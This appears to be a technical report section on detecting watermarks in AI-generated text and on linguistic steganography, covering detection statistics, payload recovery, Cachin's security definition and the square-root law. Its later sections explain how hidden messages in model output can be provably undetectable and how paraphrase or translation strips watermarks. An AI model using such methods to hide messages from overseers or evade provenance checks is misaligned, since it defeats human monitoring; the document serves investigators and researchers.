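In a simple example, a one-round tournament compares two draws from "overcast" and "grey", which are equally likely. Each word has a value of 0 or 1, and "overcast" has the higher value. Half the time both draws produce the same word. Otherwise "overcast" wins, so its overall probability is 75%. In another context "grey" has the advantage, and averaged over all possible keys each word keeps its original 50%. The standard version therefore leaves the distribution of any single response unchanged for a reader without the key.

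No public tool can check text for the deployed watermarks. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) instead tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. For each text length, they set the detection threshold so that 1% of unmarked texts would exceed it.

| Test | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
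| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Marked prose outscores unmarked prose, full length | 78% | 82% |
| Marked code outscores unmarked code, full length | 55% | 57% |

The last two rows give the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, where guessing would give 50%.

At 200 tokens, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 39, but a negative result has a ratio of about 0.6, which is only weak evidence against a watermark. Detection also improved more slowly with length than the formula implies. If every text gained evidence at the same rate, the detection rate should have risen from 39% at 200 tokens to about 72% at 400. The model probably had more choice in some texts than in others, and extra length helps little with the most predictable ones.

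Google or Anthropic may get better results than Nemecek and colleagues by using a stronger setting or a better detector. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the values, while Google's public software also includes a trained detector. But no provider has published error rates for its deployed watermark, so an investigator who receives a positive result should ask for the false positive rate for text of that length.

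### Code and other predictable text

A watermark can only affect choices that the model leaves open. In the one-round tournament, the average value of the chosen token exceeds that of unmarked text by p(1 − p)/2, where p is the probability of one of the two words. With two equally likely words, the gain is 0.125. If one word has a probability of 98%, the gain falls to 0.0098, about a thirteenth as much. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so reaching the same score would take about 160 times as many choices.

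Code contains many near-certain tokens, and the samples in the experiment were also short. Fewer than one in 100 of Gemma's samples reached 200 tokens. Between 25% and 31% of the two models' samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could distinguish them. Anthropic expects less watermarking in code and factual passages because many of their tokens are near-certain.

Some tasks leave little choice of individual words but allow several versions of a whole sentence. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) compared marks placed token by token with marks based on whole sequences. The token-level mark became much harder to detect as the quality of the output improved, and both sequence-level methods did better. An investigator can't choose the kind of mark, so a negative result on code or a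 short factual answer is almost no evidence that the text is unmarked.

### Edited and mixed text

Editing removes some of the favoured tokens. If 75% of a text's tokens are favoured and an editor replaces half of all the tokens with words chosen without the key, the favoured share falls to about 62.5% and the required length rises from 64 tokens to 256. The loss can be greater, because each replacement also changes the context for the tokens after it. *Watermarking* (2026) notes that SynthID-Text generally uses the four preceding tokens, so one changed word can affect the scores of the next four.

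Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that the watermark largely survives light editing, weakens greatly when another model paraphrases the text, and doesn't survive translation. These findings concern the general method, and Claude's or Gemini's watermark may be stronger or weaker.

Watermarks based on meaning can remain detectable after more rewording. *PASA* (2026) detected 97.5% of watermarked answers at a 1% false positive rate after another model had replaced some of their words. This doesn't help attribute text from a provider that uses a different method.

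If a person wrote most of a document, scoring it as a whole can hide a marked passage. Suppose 200 tokens of a 2,000-token article came from a watermarked model and 80% of those are favoured. The whole article scores 2.7 on average, while the passage alone scores 8.5. A detector can find the passage by scoring every 200-token window, but with about 1,800 windows the threshold has to rise to about 5.5. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tested statistics from such windows on passages as short as 300 tokens and after up to eight rounds of paraphrasing. The statistics separated marked from unmarked text more accurately than a single score for the whole passage.

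### What a positive result means

Claude's watermark is evidence that Claude chose some of the words in a text. Anthropic says the detector can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. When Claude proofreads a text, it usually contributes too few words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation by Claude is watermarked throughout.

The watermark is more useful than style for telling Claude from a model that writes like it. Kimi K3 may share Claude's habits, but Moonshot doesn't have Anthropic's key. Distillation could complicate this, because a model trained on watermarked text can inherit the watermark, as in the *WoE Wrote It?* experiment described earlier. A weak positive on a long text could therefore come from a model trained on Claude's output.

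Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now carry the text watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. A positive result doesn't show which one was involved.

A negative result can have several innocent explanations:

- Claude produced the text before Anthropic added the watermark to that model.
- The passage is short or predictable.
- Someone rewrote or translated it with another tool.
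- A developer changed the temperature or a related setting on one of six older models, which can make the mark unreliable.
- Another company's model wrote it.

An editor may not be able to test a text for a watermark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and universities. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that most people can't test a text. According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU code also lets only specialists use detectors for free-form text, because those detectors are less reliable. Public-key watermarks, such as *DHMark* (2026), would let anyone check a text without being able to forge the mark, but neither Google nor Anthropic offers one.

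Google's public detector can also return "uncertain", which is safer than forcing a yes or no. *Watermarking* proposes a way to set separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to a provider and wrongly ruling that provider out, so an auditor can be stricter about the more harmful error.

### Marks that identify a user or version

A watermark can also carry information, known as a payload. *QuantileMark* (2026) gives user IDs, model versions and timestamps as examples. A payload that includes the model version could identify which version wrote the text, which Claude's watermark leaves open.

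The simplest method assigns a separate key to each possible payload and tests the text against every key. A 32-bit payload has 4.3 billion possible values, so identifying the right one takes about 3.7 times as much text as detecting a single key, as the table above shows. The computing time for 4.3 billion tests is the larger obstacle.

Most methods encode each bit separately, using different tokens for different bits. In a 288-token text, a 32-bit payload leaves nine tokens per bit. If each token indicates the right value 75% of the time, a majority vote recovers a given bit correctly 95% of the time, but all 32 bits are right only 20% of the time. Error-correcting codes can help, but they use some of the bits.

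*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) uses every token to encode every bit of the hidden message. The key assigns each possible token a random 0 or 1 for each bit, and the model favours tokens whose values match the most bits of the message. The detector takes a majority vote across the tokens for each bit and reports a confidence level for the result. In the paper's tests, this method recovered messages, especially long ones, more accurately than earlier methods.

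*HiMark* (2026) reports 90% extraction accuracy for a 32-bit payload in 300 tokens after paraphrasing. This may be the share of bits recovered correctly, a common measure in this field. If so, and if errors are independent, an investigator would recover the whole payload, which is needed to name a user, only about 3% of the time.

Gloaguen and colleagues point out that most studies test payload recovery only on text already known to carry a watermark. A decoder that always returns an answer will also extract a payload from text written by a human. If a provider gives a million customers 20-bit IDs, out of 1,048,576 possible IDs, a random result would match a real customer about 95% of the time. The investigator must therefore establish that the watermark is present before decoding it.

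Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, organisation or conversation. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no payload either. However, Nemecek and colleagues note that a provider could identify customers without a payload by giving each one a different key, and that no outside test can rule this out. Only an audit of how the provider assigns keys could show whether it does this.

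Anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls how it chooses tokens, so a provider can't rely on a watermark added at that stage. *WoE Wrote It?* builds the watermark into the model's weights instead. Across eight models, its method detected an average of 92.5% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate. This could help a lab trace text to a stolen copy of its model.

### Hidden messages and Cachin's definition

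Hiding a message in text is called linguistic steganography. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods of hiding messages and 60 of detecting them. It reports that since large language models arrived, the field has shifted from methods that only seem secure to methods with a mathematical proof of security.

The proofs usually rely on a definition by the cryptographer Christian Cachin. He measured security by the KL divergence between ordinary text and text that contains a message, as seen by someone without the secret key. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, explains how this limits every possible detector. If α is the false positive rate and β the share of messages missed, then

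α ln[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α) / β] ≤ KL divergence

When the divergence is zero, the detection rate 1 − β equals the false positive rate α. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary texts will also flag 1% of texts with hidden messages, which is no better than picking texts at random. This is true for a text of any length, provided the divergence is zero for the whole text.

When the divergence is small but not zero, pooling texts makes hidden messages easier to detect. If the divergence is 0.01 nats per text, no detector with a 1% false positive rate can find more than about 3% of the messages by testing texts one at a time. The divergences of independent texts add up, so a set of 100 has a divergence of 1 nat, and the limit rises to about 65%.

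A watermark can satisfy the same definition for everyone except the provider. Without the key, a single response with the standard SynthID-Text mark has the same distribution as an unmarked one, but someone with the key can detect a pattern in the token choices. A collection of marked responses may still diverge from unmarked text even when each response alone does not. Nemecek and colleagues note that a fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike.

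### Attributing text that contains a hidden message

A perfectly hidden message doesn't make the model that wrote the text harder to identify. If Llama-3-8B hides a message in a text with zero divergence from its ordinary writing, every possible text is exactly as likely as it would be without the message. The log-likelihood ratio between Llama and any other model therefore has the same average and the same variation. By the earlier calculation, distinguishing Llama from its ORPO fine-tune at odds of 1,000 to 1 would still take about 160 words on average.

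An investigator can use ordinary attribution methods and reference samples without knowing whether a text contains a hidden message. A confident attribution to Llama is not evidence for or against one.

A small divergence also limits the effect on attribution, because the chance that any method names a particular model can change by at most √(KL/2). For a divergence of 0.01 nats, that limit is about seven percentage points, and the actual change will usually be smaller. A crude hiding method with a large divergence could change the wording enough to cause a wrong attribution.

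The definition of perfect security depends on what counts as ordinary text. If ordinary text means the model's own writing, perfect security means only that the text looks like normal output from that model under the same prompt and settings. An AI-text detector can still recognise it as machine-written, and that alone may arouse suspicion if the sender claims to be a person.

### The square-root law

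Many hiding methods are imperfect, and the payload they can keep hidden grows much more slowly than the text. Ker's simplest version of the square-root law treats the cover (the material that carries the message) as n independent bits. The message uses about m of these bits. Each bit it uses is 1 with probability q, and every other bit is 1 with a different probability p.

A detector can count the ones. The message shifts the expected count by m(q − p), while chance moves it by about √[np(1 − p)], so the detector's score is

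z = m(q − p) / √[np(1 − p)]

To keep this score constant, m must grow in proportion to √n. Suppose p = 0.5 and q = 0.6.

| Cover length | Bits used for the message | Shift in the count | Chance variation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 2 |

A cover text four times as long can therefore hide only twice the payload at the same risk of detection. In the last row, the sender uses the same share of the longer cover as in the first row, and the score doubles. A watermark also affects a roughly constant share of the tokens, so its score grows with the square root of the text's length, and detection eventually becomes almost certain.

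By Ker's theorem, if m grows faster than √n, some detector becomes as accurate as desired once the cover is long enough, but if m grows more slowly, every detector eventually becomes useless.

The law depends on several assumptions:

- The method leaves a statistical trace. If the divergence is zero, the law doesn't apply and the safe payload can grow in direct proportion to the cover.
- The parts of the cover are independent. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) extended the result in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* to sequences in which each part depends on the previous one. Language has much longer dependencies.
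- The detector knows how ordinary covers and message-bearing ones behave. A real detector has to estimate this from samples and may need more text.
- The secret key is long enough. Ker reports that it must grow at least in proportion to the payload, or else even a payload that obeys the law becomes detectable.

Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich tested the law on real hiding methods in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), and Ker reports that results from the detectors of the time fit it. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) describes the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect methods. The law also applies to a batch of separate covers, so 400 texts can safely hold about twice the total payload of 100.

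Researchers developed the law mainly for images, where nobody knows the exact distribution of ordinary covers. Filler and colleagues thought perfect security was unlikely for such material. Anyone who runs a language model has access to its probabilities, so zero divergence is a more realistic goal for model-generated text. An investigator therefore can't assume that a long enough text will reveal a hidden message.

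### Detectors tested on model-generated text

Recent experiments agree with the theory. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) trained two neural detectors, based on BERT and RoBERTa, to detect hidden messages in text generated by three language models. Their accuracy was around 50%, the same as guessing. Three people also did poorly when judging a mixture of 250 texts with messages and 250 without.

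A score of 50% on single texts is weaker evidence of security than a proof, because a better detector might pick up a signal these two missed. Even a tiny advantage would matter to someone with many texts. By the pooling formula used earlier for related models, a detector that is right 52% of the time on single texts would be right 95% of the time on sets of about 1,100 independent texts.

Testing at several lengths would be more informative. If the divergence is zero, accuracy should stay at 50% for 100 tokens, 1,000 tokens and sets of many texts. If accuracy rises with length, the method leaves a trace, and the rate of increase shows how much text a detector would need.
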